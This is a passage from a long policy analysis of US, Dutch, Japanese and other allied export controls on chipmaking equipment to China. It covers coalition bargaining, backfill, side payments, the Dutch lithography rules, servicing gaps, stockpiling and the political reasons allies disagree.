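If the three states all withheld exports, they would gain 42 in security and lose 30 in sales in total. The coalition still fails because each ally wants as much as it would earn as the only seller, and they can't both be the only seller.

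Trust matters even without backfill. If an ally accepts a payment of 4 and withholds while its partner secretly sells, the ally gets 4 instead of the 10 it could have had by selling.

The leader can also try to change the payoffs. If shared intelligence convinced each ally that withholding was worth 10 to it, each would need only 10 in compensation to turn down the backfill sales, and the total of 20 would equal the leader's gain. Or the leader could stop controlling items that other suppliers can easily replace.

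The example probably exaggerates the allies' bargaining power, because in it a single seller can defeat the controls. If a small supplier stays out of a real coalition, China may get only a few machines or inferior ones, so the leader can refuse what that supplier demands for joining.

### When one state's control is enough

If only one state can make an item, that state's control is enough to block supply. No other state can replace the withheld sales, and there are no partners to monitor. But the state with the monopoly may not be the one that most wants to deny the item. If an ally were the only supplier in the example, it would still lose 4 by withholding, though the leader would have only one ally to compensate and no sales of its own to lose.

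EUV lithography is the clearest real case. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 CSIS paper by Gregory Allen, cites a Reuters report that the United States persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to cancel ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. No other company could fill the order.

The United States had monopolies too. Its October 2022 rules named 11 types of advanced equipment that, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, had no foreign substitute, so Washington could act alone, at least for a time.

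### Why the United States moved first

The United States imposed its October 2022 controls alone after months of trying to persuade allies to join. CSIS gives two reasons for not waiting longer. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so further talks would have let them buy more. The administration also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. Benson's *Bargaining Chips* reports that Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, called acting alone a "down payment" to show that the United States had "skin in the game". The costs looked large at the time, with Lam Research expecting to lose about $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023 and KLA nearly $900 million.

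By imposing controls alone, the United States risked its companies' monopolies on some chipmaking tools. While American companies dominated a type of tool, Dutch and Japanese companies had little reason to spend billions of dollars developing a rival that might win only a small and unprofitable share of the market. Once American companies had to stop selling that tool in China, the same investment could win a monopoly there. CSIS estimated that China alone would probably need decades to replace the American equipment, but with Dutch or Japanese help it might need only a year or two.

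A year or two seems short for products that would cost billions to develop, unless the foreign companies already had much of the technology. But a state that withdraws its own products does raise the reward for making substitutes, so foreign availability may be low when a control begins and higher a few years later. CSIS called the possible result a "policy disaster", in which American companies would lose revenue, foreign rivals would grow stronger and the Chinese military would be barely affected.

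Going first also changes the bargaining. It shows allies that the leader will share the losses, but it opens the gap in the market that makes backfilling profitable. In the example, a leader that has stopped selling and cannot start again gets nothing unless the coalition forms, so it would rather pay the full 28 and keep 2. It would accept this only because it has already given up the 10 it used to earn.

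In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and, according to CSIS's sources, to stop their companies from selling China replacements for the American equipment it could no longer buy. CSIS said that the American gamble of imposing controls first had paid off. It is hard to know how much the American example contributed, since both governments also had to consider what Washington might do to their companies if they refused.

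### Did other countries' toolmakers take the business?

By November 2024, Reinsch and colleagues were reporting that backfill was happening anyway. Several American toolmakers told them they had rapidly lost business in Chinese chip factories to suppliers from other countries, including Japan, Israel and South Korea. One interviewee described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American components and advertising its products as outside US jurisdiction. An investor in the memory maker YMTC had told the *Financial Times* that the company bought Chinese equipment where it could and otherwise looked for suppliers outside the United States.

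The toolmakers who gave these interviews had an interest in the answer, and two American companies among them, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the report. Reinsch and colleagues concede that public data are too scarce to measure how much business moved. They cite Japanese exports of chipmaking equipment and related tools to China, which were 82 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. But Chinese factories were stockpiling at the time, so they would have bought more Japanese tools even if no American company had lost an order.

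*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used company accounts from many industries to examine what happened after Washington put Chinese companies on its control lists. Non-American companies that already supplied the listed companies earned more revenue and profit. American suppliers lost revenue, and their share prices fell by 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value.

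This is better evidence than interviews, although it covers much more than chip tools. Crosignani and colleagues also use a poor main example, China's increased purchases of lithography machines from ASML while American controls tightened. No American company makes competing machines, so ASML was not replacing forbidden American sales.

The same difficulty affects *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025 by the House Select Committee on the CCP after it investigated China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. Using figures from the five largest toolmakers, the committee found that the two non-American ones, ASML and Tokyo Electron, had substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as American controls tightened. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, so its gains could well include backfill, while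 ASML's lithography sales could not. Partial figures for 2025 showed a slight fall in the two companies' combined sales to restricted buyers. McGuire (2025) also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that weaker Dutch and Japanese controls were moving market share away from American firms.

Allen's figures seem to be evidence against backfill, but they cannot rule it out. In every year from 2016 to 2024, the three largest American toolmakers increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere, though the 2024 figures are partly estimates. The leading Dutch and Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere. CSIS attributes this mainly to Chinese customers who bought early because they expected more controls. These figures only compare China with other markets, and American companies can sell more every year in a booming market and still lose share. Reinsch and colleagues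 say this happened.

To measure backfill, researchers would need to compare American and foreign sales of the same type of tool to the same Chinese customers. Reinsch and colleagues suggest that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers to find out, among other things, who wins Chinese tenders. Some backfill is likely on current evidence, especially in etching and deposition, where several countries have capable suppliers. But nobody has shown how large it is.

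### The case for compensating allies

Sojun Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that allies will not sustain the controls unless Washington acknowledges and offsets their uneven costs. Park gives Japan as an example. When the Japanese government agreed in 2023 to restrict key equipment, some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo worried about provoking China and harming companies that relied on Chinese customers. The three-supplier example leaves out this fear of retaliation, so an ally may need more compensation than its lost sales suggest.

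The case for compensating allies is strong when the country leading the controls values denying China the technology far more than its allies do, as American officials appear to. Reinsch and colleagues write that appeals to a shared danger have not closed this gap, and they recommend offering allies shared intelligence or economic opportunities. They add that the United States will probably have to drop some of its own restrictions, including those on 14- and 16-nanometre chips, which the industry rarely considers advanced.

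Washington has already compensated allies, though it seldom calls it that. Shortly after the October 2022 rules, it gave South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment for their advanced plants in China. In December 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from new American rules on foreign-made tools. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes these exemptions as given in exchange for controls that the two governments would adopt themselves. Just Security reports that a trade agreement gives Taiwan better access to the American market and in return requires it to write the US foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

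Some of the cost may also be smaller than it looks. If a chip is not made in China, a factory elsewhere will probably make it, and that factory will need tools. In 2024 ASML's chief financial officer told investors that the company forecasts worldwide demand for wafers and cares little where the factories are. Crosignani and colleagues, however, found no sign that American suppliers replaced their lost Chinese customers with new ones elsewhere within three years. Toolmakers may do better than the average exporter, because demand for chips moves more easily than demand for many other products. Even so, the new orders may go to a different country's toolmakers.

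### Objections to side payments

Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions from restrictions that Washington itself had written, and their officials could reasonably see this as the withdrawal of a threat rather than a benefit. Before the 2023 deal, Benson had questioned whether allies would see American offers as incentives or as coercion. She expected them to want political cover as well as money, and warned that persuading them would use up influence Washington might need for later controls.

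An ally may also reject a generous offer because it fears becoming dependent. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a game-theory study of American chip controls, draws on political scientist James Morrow's work on unequal alliances. A dominant state can use rewards and punishments to keep allies from defecting, but one that becomes too dominant can trap them in policies that harm their interests.

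Payments also give governments a reason to appear reluctant, because Washington cannot observe how much a Dutch or Japanese cabinet values denying China the technology. A government that would have joined without payment therefore has a reason to ask for 4.

The promise to pay must also be believable, because a toolmaker may lose a Chinese customer for good, while an American authorisation can expire after a year. Park points out that disputes within the Trump administration over Nvidia's H20 chip have already cast doubt on Washington's commitment to its own restrictions.

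### Companies and cabinets inside each state

The three-supplier example also treats each state as a single actor, although the company that loses sales is separate from the government that values security. Better trade terms for a country as a whole may not help its toolmaker. Reinsch and colleagues note that toolmakers have considerable influence in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Governments there may therefore give toolmakers' losses more weight than a security benefit spread thinly across the whole population.

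American companies have not always acted in line with American policy either. In 2016 the three largest American equipment makers sold about 1.1 times as much chipmaking equipment in China as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so roughly two-thirds of what they sold must have shipped from other countries. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that covered only exports from American soil. *Preserving the Chokepoints*, published before the 2022 rules by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had advised against unilateral equipment controls partly because companies could ship from their foreign factories. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Lam may also have redirected some sales from restricted Chinese companies to newer ones that Washington had not yet listed, but it did not accuse Lam of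 breaking the law.

Because governments grant the licences, the numbers in the example could stand for the weight each cabinet gives to security and to its companies. The arithmetic would still hold, but the numbers could then change with an election or a new coalition, and Washington would have to win over whoever could block the policy. In early 2023 the Dutch governing coalition had a thin majority, but CSIS noted that ministers could probably impose the new licence requirements without a vote in parliament, which left Washington with fewer people to persuade.

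## What allied controls on chipmaking equipment cover

A government that persuades an ally to adopt export controls needs to know what the ally will withhold. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. CSIS explains that American officials had decided South Korea lacked "equivalent controls".

"Equivalent" controls could mean that both governments list the same machines, or that they make the same decision when a company applies to sell one of those machines to a particular Chinese factory. A stricter meaning would be that the factory is no better off under one government's rules than under the other's. Whether it is better off also depends on spare parts, repairs and tools that neither government has listed.

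American controls depend on both the machine and the factory buying it, while Dutch and Japanese controls depend mainly on the machine. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC, for example, has some factories that make 14-nanometre chips and others that make older 28-nanometre ones. Under the American rules of October 2022, according to CSIS, the 14-nanometre factories faced a presumption of denial for all American equipment, including ordinary tools that also make older chips. The 28-nanometre factories could still buy the ordinary tools, but not the advanced ones on the American list. Under the Dutch and Japanese rules, an exporter needs a licence to sell a listed machine to either kind of factory, and usually needs none for an unlisted machine. So even if the three countries' lists were identical, a Japanese company could sell an unlisted etching tool to a 14-nanometre factory when its American competitor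 could not.

### The 2019 decision on EUV machines

Allied controls are most similar for EUV machines. The Wassenaar members' control list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. The Dutch government could therefore stop ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019 by withholding the licence, without a new law. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that it did so at the last minute, under heavy American pressure.

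According to CSIS, the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers of China acquiring ASML's technology. The Dutch Defence Ministry later reached a similar view in an internal memo of October 2020, which concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would increase the chance that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. But the memo was written a year after the decision and mentions an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so it is weak evidence that the Dutch would have acted without being asked.

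In June 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Unless a machine did reach China, the United States and the Netherlands both list EUV machines, make the same licence decisions about them and have kept them out of the country.

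### The unpublished arrangement of January 2023

Immersion DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the Wassenaar wavelength limit does not cover them. At the start of 2023, Dutch law did not require a licence to sell them to China either. American, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed in late January to change this, but they did not publish the terms. CSIS thought the three governments kept quiet in the hope that China would be less likely to retaliate. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because they still had details to work out.

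CSIS used each country's industry, the American rules and Dutch law to estimate what the allied controls cover. Its sources had confirmed the limits on advanced lithography, and CSIS inferred that the governments had set the threshold at immersion DUV. It also expected them to follow the American practice of treating foreign-owned factories in China more leniently than Chinese-owned ones.

The published Dutch rules at first covered only the newest immersion machines. They don't mention who owns the factory, but officials could still consider ownership when deciding on a licence. CSIS expected the Dutch to base the rules on Article 4 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), which allows a member state to require a licence for an unlisted item that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch instead used Article 9, which lets a member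 state add items to its own list for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 9 is easier to use for a whole class of machines because officials don't have to connect each sale with a nuclear weapon or a missile.

Because the governments never published the arrangement, outsiders can compare the three countries' rules with each other but not with what the governments promised.

### The Dutch regulation

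The Dutch *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) forbids anyone to export advanced chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. The minister signed the rule on 23 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. The full text is in the Staatscourant, the government gazette.

The regulation names no country. "Export" means taking goods out of the EU, so under this rule ASML needs a licence to send a machine to Taiwan or China, but not to Germany. The application must name the destination and the end user. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can later withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy. In Dutch law, the 2023 deal is a licence requirement for every destination outside the EU, although Just Security describes it as a countrywide ban on the most advanced immersion machines.

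The first list had six entries. Three covered tools that deposit or grow particular layers on a wafer, two covered EUV pellicles (thin films that keep dust off the mask) and the machines that make them, and one covered lithography machines. The list also included specially designed parts, software and technology for this equipment.

The lithography entry describes ASML's newest immersion machines without naming them. A machine that uses 193-nanometre light needs a licence if it meets two conditions. One is that the smallest feature it can print must be 45 nanometres or less by this formula:

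smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. With 193-nanometre light, the formula gives 45 nanometres or less only if the aperture is at least about 1.07. A lens needs the water in an immersion machine to reach an aperture above 1, so the condition includes immersion machines and excludes dry ones. Wassenaar's list has the same 45-nanometre threshold, but CSIS found that it covers only EUV machines, so the constant in the formula matters as much as the threshold.

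The other condition is that the machine's overlay error, the misalignment between one pattern and the one beneath it, is 1.50 nanometres or less. Accurate overlay is especially important in multiple patterning, because the separate exposures have to line up. ASML's NXT:2000i and later models met the overlay condition. Its older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i did not, so ASML could still sell them to China without a Dutch licence, although factories can use them for multiple patterning too.

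### Later changes to the Dutch list

The Dutch government has since changed the list three times.

| In force | Main change | Time between publication and start | Licence applications expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Newest immersion DUV machines, EUV pellicles, some deposition and growth tools | About nine weeks | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
| 7 September 2024 | Older immersion DUV machines | One day | 9 at first, then 5 a year |
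| 1 April 2025 | Inspection and measurement tools, more deposition tools, cleaning tools, upgrades and mask software | About eleven weeks | No estimate |
| 15 November 2025 | Newest immersion machines and some other items moved to the EU-wide list | None; the rule applied retroactively | No estimate |

Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 2 september* (2024) extended export controls to machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, a range that includes the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The minister explained that these machines, too, could help make chips for advanced military uses. The government expected only a handful of licence applications, but one application may cover several machines, so the estimate does not show how many sales the change would affect.

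Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025) extended the Dutch control list well beyond lithography. The additions include systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on a patterned wafer, and any equipment designed to make a listed lithography machine process at least 1 per cent more wafers an hour. This low threshold matters for machines already in China, since a factory that cannot buy another may try to get more out of the ones it has.

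In the latest change, the European Commission added many of the Dutch items to the list that all EU members must apply in September 2025, and Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed them from the Dutch national list. The EU list now includes the newest immersion machines, but the older ones, including the NXT:1980i, and most of the tools added in April 2025 are still only on the Dutch list.

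An EU-wide entry makes it harder for a company to avoid the control by exporting from another member state. It also means China cannot blame the Netherlands alone for the listing. But member states can still make different licensing decisions. As CSIS notes, the EU can require them to demand a licence, but a national government could still approve every application.

### Japan's 23 types of equipment

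Japan announced in March 2023 that it would require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and it began enforcing the rule in July. The list covers cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection tools. It was broader than the first Dutch list because Japanese companies make more kinds of tools than Dutch companies do.

Japan based its controls on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which it had tightened after the Toshiba affair. The act lets the government control goods whose export would obstruct "international peace and security". Like the Dutch, the Japanese did not name a target. "We do not have one particular country in mind", said Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister. CSIS cites a Reuters report of July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

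In September 2024 Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for a new transistor design, in which the gate surrounds the channel, to its export control list. In January 2025 it announced plans to add 21 more items, including further chipmaking tools. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024 still went to China, which suggests that the list didn't restrict most of the trade. Older tools need no licence, so these sales don't show that companies broke the rules.

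### Six governments compared

The table draws mainly on CSIS's March 2025 survey of legal powers and adds the later Dutch changes. "Regime lists" are the lists that Wassenaar and similar groups agree on.

| | Listed items | Named users | Uses of unlisted items | Services | China-wide rules | Licensing policy for chip tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Regime lists and many national additions | Entity List, with many chip companies | Weapons of mass destruction; advanced chips and tools to make them | Weapons of mass destruction, including support for advanced chip factories in China | Yes | Presumption of denial for most Chinese-owned factories |
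| Netherlands | EU list and national list of chip tools | None, except through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No | Case by case |
| Japan | Regime lists and national additions | List limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | No | No presumption of denial as of July 2023 |
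| Germany | EU list and national additions, including dry etching and wafer inspection | None, except through sanctions | Same as the Netherlands | Same as the Netherlands | No | No China-specific policy published |
| South Korea | Regime lists | List based on UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | No | No China-specific policy published |
| Taiwan | Regime lists and special rules for China | National entity list | Weapons of mass destruction | None under export control law | Partly, for 12 categories of equipment | No presumption reported |

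All six governments can list items, but they differ most in the other columns. Taiwan comes closest to the American approach because it names China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. Germany added its chip tools in July 2024, and officials told CSIS that the aim was to align with American controls. Germany's controls apply in principle to all countries, but in practice it exempts EU members and other allies.

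The table understates what South Korea and Taiwan can do, because both also use laws other than export controls. South Korean companies need the trade ministry's approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies", and the government has used this law to stop transfers to China that would hurt Korean industry. Taiwan reviews travel to China by employees who work on its own core technologies. But an August 2024 study from DSET, a research institute funded by the Taiwanese government, found that Taiwanese engineers were working on controlled AI chips for the Chinese company Bitmain. They worked remotely, so a travel review could not have stopped them.

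### Kevin Wolf's list of gaps

Kevin Wolf, who later proposed a successor to CoCom, told a Senate committee in February 2023 what he expected the Dutch and Japanese controls to leave out. CSIS quotes his testimony at length.

Wolf expected that Dutch and Japanese engineers would face nothing like the American licence requirement for helping an advanced Chinese chip factory, and that no ally would adopt anything like the Entity List. Two years later, CSIS found that no ally had publicly imposed Entity List-style controls on Chinese chip or AI companies. Taiwan then added Huawei and SMIC to its own list in June 2025.

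The last gap on Wolf's list concerned Chinese toolmakers. The United States restricts items for making chipmaking equipment in China, so an American company may need a licence to sell an ordinary valve to a Chinese company that builds etching tools. Wolf said the allies would have no equivalent rule. The Dutch regulation, which came out after he spoke, narrows this gap a little by covering specially designed parts for listed machines and the technology needed to produce them. A Dutch company therefore could not freely sell a Chinese rival the plans for an immersion scanner. The regulation does not cover ordinary motors, pumps and valves.

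CSIS adds that allies may not apply a presumption of denial. This is true of the written policy, but the difference may be smaller in practice for the best machines. Mint's *US-China tech war* quotes ASML executives as saying in January 2024 that they did not expect licences to sell the NXT:2000 and later models to China that year. For those machines, Dutch case-by-case review seems to have worked much like a presumption of denial, at least in ASML's view.

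A company can also avoid its home country's export controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal. Toolmakers would find this harder than chemical companies, because a lithography machine has many specialised suppliers and the Dutch rule also covers the technology for making it. Production of tools with simpler supply chains would be easier to move.

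### Who may service the machines

Whether allied rules cover servicing depends on whether a visiting engineer brings a replacement part, installs software, uses confidential repair instructions or only cleans and adjusts the machine. The Dutch regulation covers specially designed parts for listed lithography machines, and software and technology for their "use", which the EU defines to include maintenance and repair. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports that companies could export and maintain DUV machines without a licence before the new requirement. So the Dutch government already has considerable power over servicing listed machines.

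The Dutch government has not used that power to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that the government had "allegedly" declined to renew ASML's licence to provide servicing and spare parts there. But IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) treats servicing as still permitted in November 2026, and the MATCH Act would hardly need to end servicing that had already stopped. Perhaps the refusal covered only some machines or customers, or the government later granted new licences.

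The controls leave two gaps in servicing. The Dutch government could withhold much of what ASML needs to service listed machines, but it prefers to decide case by case. Dutch law generally does not cover the servicing of unlisted machines, such as dry lithography systems. A Dutch engineer can therefore usually repair a dry system in an advanced Chinese factory without a licence, whereas an American engineer would need one.

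### Do allies lack the law or the will?

CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why the Dutch and Japanese governments moved slowly, because both eventually acted under existing laws. It leaves open whether American diplomacy was poor or the allies lacked political will.

The argument is convincing for listed items. The Japanese law dated from 1949 and the EU regulation from 2021, so neither government had to wait for its parliament. South Korea did face a legal obstacle, because its Foreign Trade Act allowed only controls agreed in the international regimes. An amendment in August 2024 also allowed controls based on "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could cover an arrangement like that of January 2023. But by March 2025, South Korea still had not restricted any chipmaking equipment beyond the regime lists. Seven months is a short time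 to write a new control, but the delay suggests that the old law was not the only obstacle.

The argument also works fairly well for services. The allies' powers over services are mostly tied to weapons of mass destruction, but so was the American power until officials stretched it to cover chipmaking in 2022. Japanese officials could try the same reasoning, although they or a court might find it unpersuasive.

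European governments have weaker legal authority to restrict exports to named companies than to restrict exports of listed items. EU members have no export control list of foreign companies, so they must use sanctions, which need the agreement of every member government. German officials told CSIS that they would also need sanctions to restrict exports to one country. A Dutch minister can block the export of a listed scanner to SMIC, but to stop Dutch companies from selling ordinary pumps to a Chinese toolmaker, the minister would need either evidence of a link to weapons or the agreement of 26 other governments.

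### What the delay cost

The American rules came out in October 2022, but the Japanese rules took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September. Both governments had announced their plans in March, so Chinese companies had months of warning. A *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

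This is an increase of about 72 per cent, and the timing makes stockpiling a likely cause. But the extra $2.1 billion does not precisely measure the delay's effect. Chinese companies were also building factories for older chips, and the total includes tools that no government planned to restrict, but it excludes early purchases made in other months. A better test would compare imports of the tools that were about to need licences with imports of those that were not.

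Buyers had even longer to stock up on older immersion machines, which needed no Dutch licence until September 2024. Just Security reports that Chinese companies rushed to buy them and then used multiple patterning to make more advanced chips. The Dutch government seems to have learned from this, because it gave only one day's notice when it listed the machines. It said it wanted to avoid harm to the industry as far as possible and had involved the companies in preparing the change. Four months later it again gave long notice, announcing controls on inspection and deposition tools eleven weeks ahead so that companies could prepare, which also gave their Chinese customers time to order.

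The stockpile has kept growing. Citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, IO+ reported in October 2026 that Chinese manufacturers had bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 were thought to be running in Chinese factories. Neither figure separates immersion machines from dry ones. The spending continued for more than a year after the Dutch had listed the older immersion machines. Either Chinese companies did most of their buying before September 2024, or much of the money went on dry machines, or the Dutch government approved many licences. Without published licence decisions, it is hard to tell which explanation is right, and therefore how strong the Dutch controls are.

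The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion, according to IO+. If so, even a complete halt to new sales would take years to limit their growth. But the machines still need parts, software and engineers, so the Dutch government's decisions on servicing could affect their factories much sooner than its decisions on new sales.

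## Why allies disagree over restricting China

The Dutch government could stop ASML's engineers from servicing listed machines in China, but has so far chosen not to. Money is one reason for such choices, and the one American critics tend to give. Allied governments also disagree with Washington about how dangerous China is, how it might retaliate against them, who should decide their security policy, and whether the United States will keep to its own rules. A minister who opposes a control can cite all of these reasons, so it is hard to tell from speeches which ones affect the decision. Particular cases are better evidence, because some of the reasons would lead us to expect things that didn't happen.

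### How dangerous China looks

If fear of China decided policy, the states nearest to it would have the strictest controls, and Taiwan roughly fits that pattern. China claims the island as its territory, and President Lai Ching-te called China a "foreign hostile force" in March 2025. Three months later, his government put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted companies. Taiwanese critics have often objected more to what the government gives the United States than to what it withholds from China. When TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States, Ma Ying-jeou, a former president from the Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with Beijing, accused the government of giving the company away.

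Japan shows that a government can fear China and still refuse to do what the United States asks. Its 2022 National Security Strategy describes China's conduct as "the greatest strategic challenge" to Japan, which is close to the American view. Yet Japan declined to adopt a presumption of denial for chip tools. When Washington threatened in 2024 to apply its own rules to Japanese tools, unnamed Japanese officials said they would not comply, according to CEPA.

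The Dutch worry more about Chinese spying, takeovers and economic dependence than about war. Their intelligence service, the AIVD, mainly had these dangers in mind in 2023 when it called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security. A government with these worries will guard its companies' knowledge closely but may see little harm in selling China more older chipmaking machines. This helps to explain why the Netherlands intervened forcefully in 2025 at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, while resisting further limits on ASML.

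Germany's 2023 strategy on China describes China as a "partner, competitor and systemic rival", a description the EU had used since 2019. Ministers can agree on this description and still disagree about particular deals. In October 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz let the Chinese shipping company COSCO buy a minority stake in a Hamburg port terminal, although six ministries objected. Two weeks later the cabinet blocked the sale of a chip factory in Dortmund to a Chinese-owned company.

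### What the toolmakers earn in China

The five largest toolmakers all came to depend more on China as the controls tightened. The table gives China's rounded share of each company's sales, based on company reports. Financial years end in March for Tokyo Electron, June for Lam Research and KLA, October for Applied Materials and December for ASML.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
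| ASML (new machines only) | 14% | 29% | 41% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron | Over 25% | About 25% | Over 40% | About 40% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 sales vary, partly because ASML reports sales of new machines separately from its income for servicing and upgrades. China accounted for 33 per cent of machine sales and, it appears, 29 per cent of all sales. IO+ applies the 33 per cent to the company's whole revenue of €32.7 billion, although it covers only machines. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a CSIS analysis of the transatlantic dispute, gives 27 per cent of revenue for 2025, which matches neither figure. In 2024 China's share was 41 per cent of machine sales and 36 per cent of all sales. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026.

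ASML's sales to China probably do not explain Dutch policy on their own. If they did, the government should have resisted restrictions most when China was buying the most. Instead, it began requiring licences for older immersion machines in September 2024, the year China's share of ASML's sales peaked, and fought new American demands hardest in 2026, when ASML expected that share to have halved. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese customers had already stocked up by September 2024, so the new rule cost ASML less than the share suggests. The MATCH Act, the American bill of 2026, would also restrict much more than the Dutch did in 2024. But a government that cared only about ASML's income would probably not have imposed the 2024 rule.

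American toolmakers see foreign toolmakers' sales to China as a reward for letting the United States bear the cost of controls. CEPA reported in 2024 that the American companies felt punished while ASML and Tokyo Electron made the sales they could not. The table partly supports this. In the first financial year after the October 2022 controls, China's share of sales fell at all three American companies and doubled at ASML. But ASML does not compete with them, and when China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales jumped in 2024, theirs jumped too. Their stronger complaint is that it is unfair for an American company to have to turn away Chinese customers that a Japanese competitor may lawfully serve, even if that competitor wins few of the orders.

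Some allied executives suspect that the United States uses security arguments to help its own industry. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the American push for restrictions was becoming more "economically motivated". He has an interest in saying so, just as Lam and Applied Materials have an interest in tighter Dutch and Japanese rules.

### South Korea's factories in China

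Restrictions on chipmaking tools would hurt South Korea more by cutting off its chipmakers' access to them than by reducing its own tool sales. Samsung makes roughly 40 per cent of its flash storage in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. Both factories in China need foreign equipment to stay competitive, so the South Korean government has spent much of its effort asking the US government to let them have it.

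In 2023 the United States made the two companies' one-year authorisations for American equipment open-ended. In August 2025 it announced it would withdraw them at the end of the year, and it then returned to yearly permission. According to CSIS, China has also required chip factories since December 2025 to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Samsung may therefore have to satisfy officials in both Washington and Beijing to get a new lithography machine for a plant in China.

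These factories give the South Korean government two reasons for caution. Strict controls on tools could harm its own companies' plants, and if it angered China, Chinese officials could retaliate against them. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. American politicians did not want Samsung and SK Hynix to take over Micron's customers, but South Korea's vice trade minister said that was up to the companies.

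South Korea's President Lee Jae-myung has moved closer to Washington than his earlier remarks suggested. As opposition leader in 2024, he mocked the government for antagonising Beijing and said that South Korea could simply say "thank you" to both China and Taiwan. In August 2025, as president, he told an audience in Washington that his country could no longer depend on the United States for security and on China for its economy. He added that geography still obliged it to manage relations with China.

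### Who should decide

The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected both to the United States dictating Dutch policy and to the restrictions in the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales. On 26 November 2026 he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the bill. He also said it went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

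The Dutch government has repeated both objections all year. In May it said it wanted to remain responsible for its own export control policy and to judge licences case by case (IO+, *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules*, 2026). In June Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after talks with his American counterpart, according to NL Times (*Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). By November the government was calling the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

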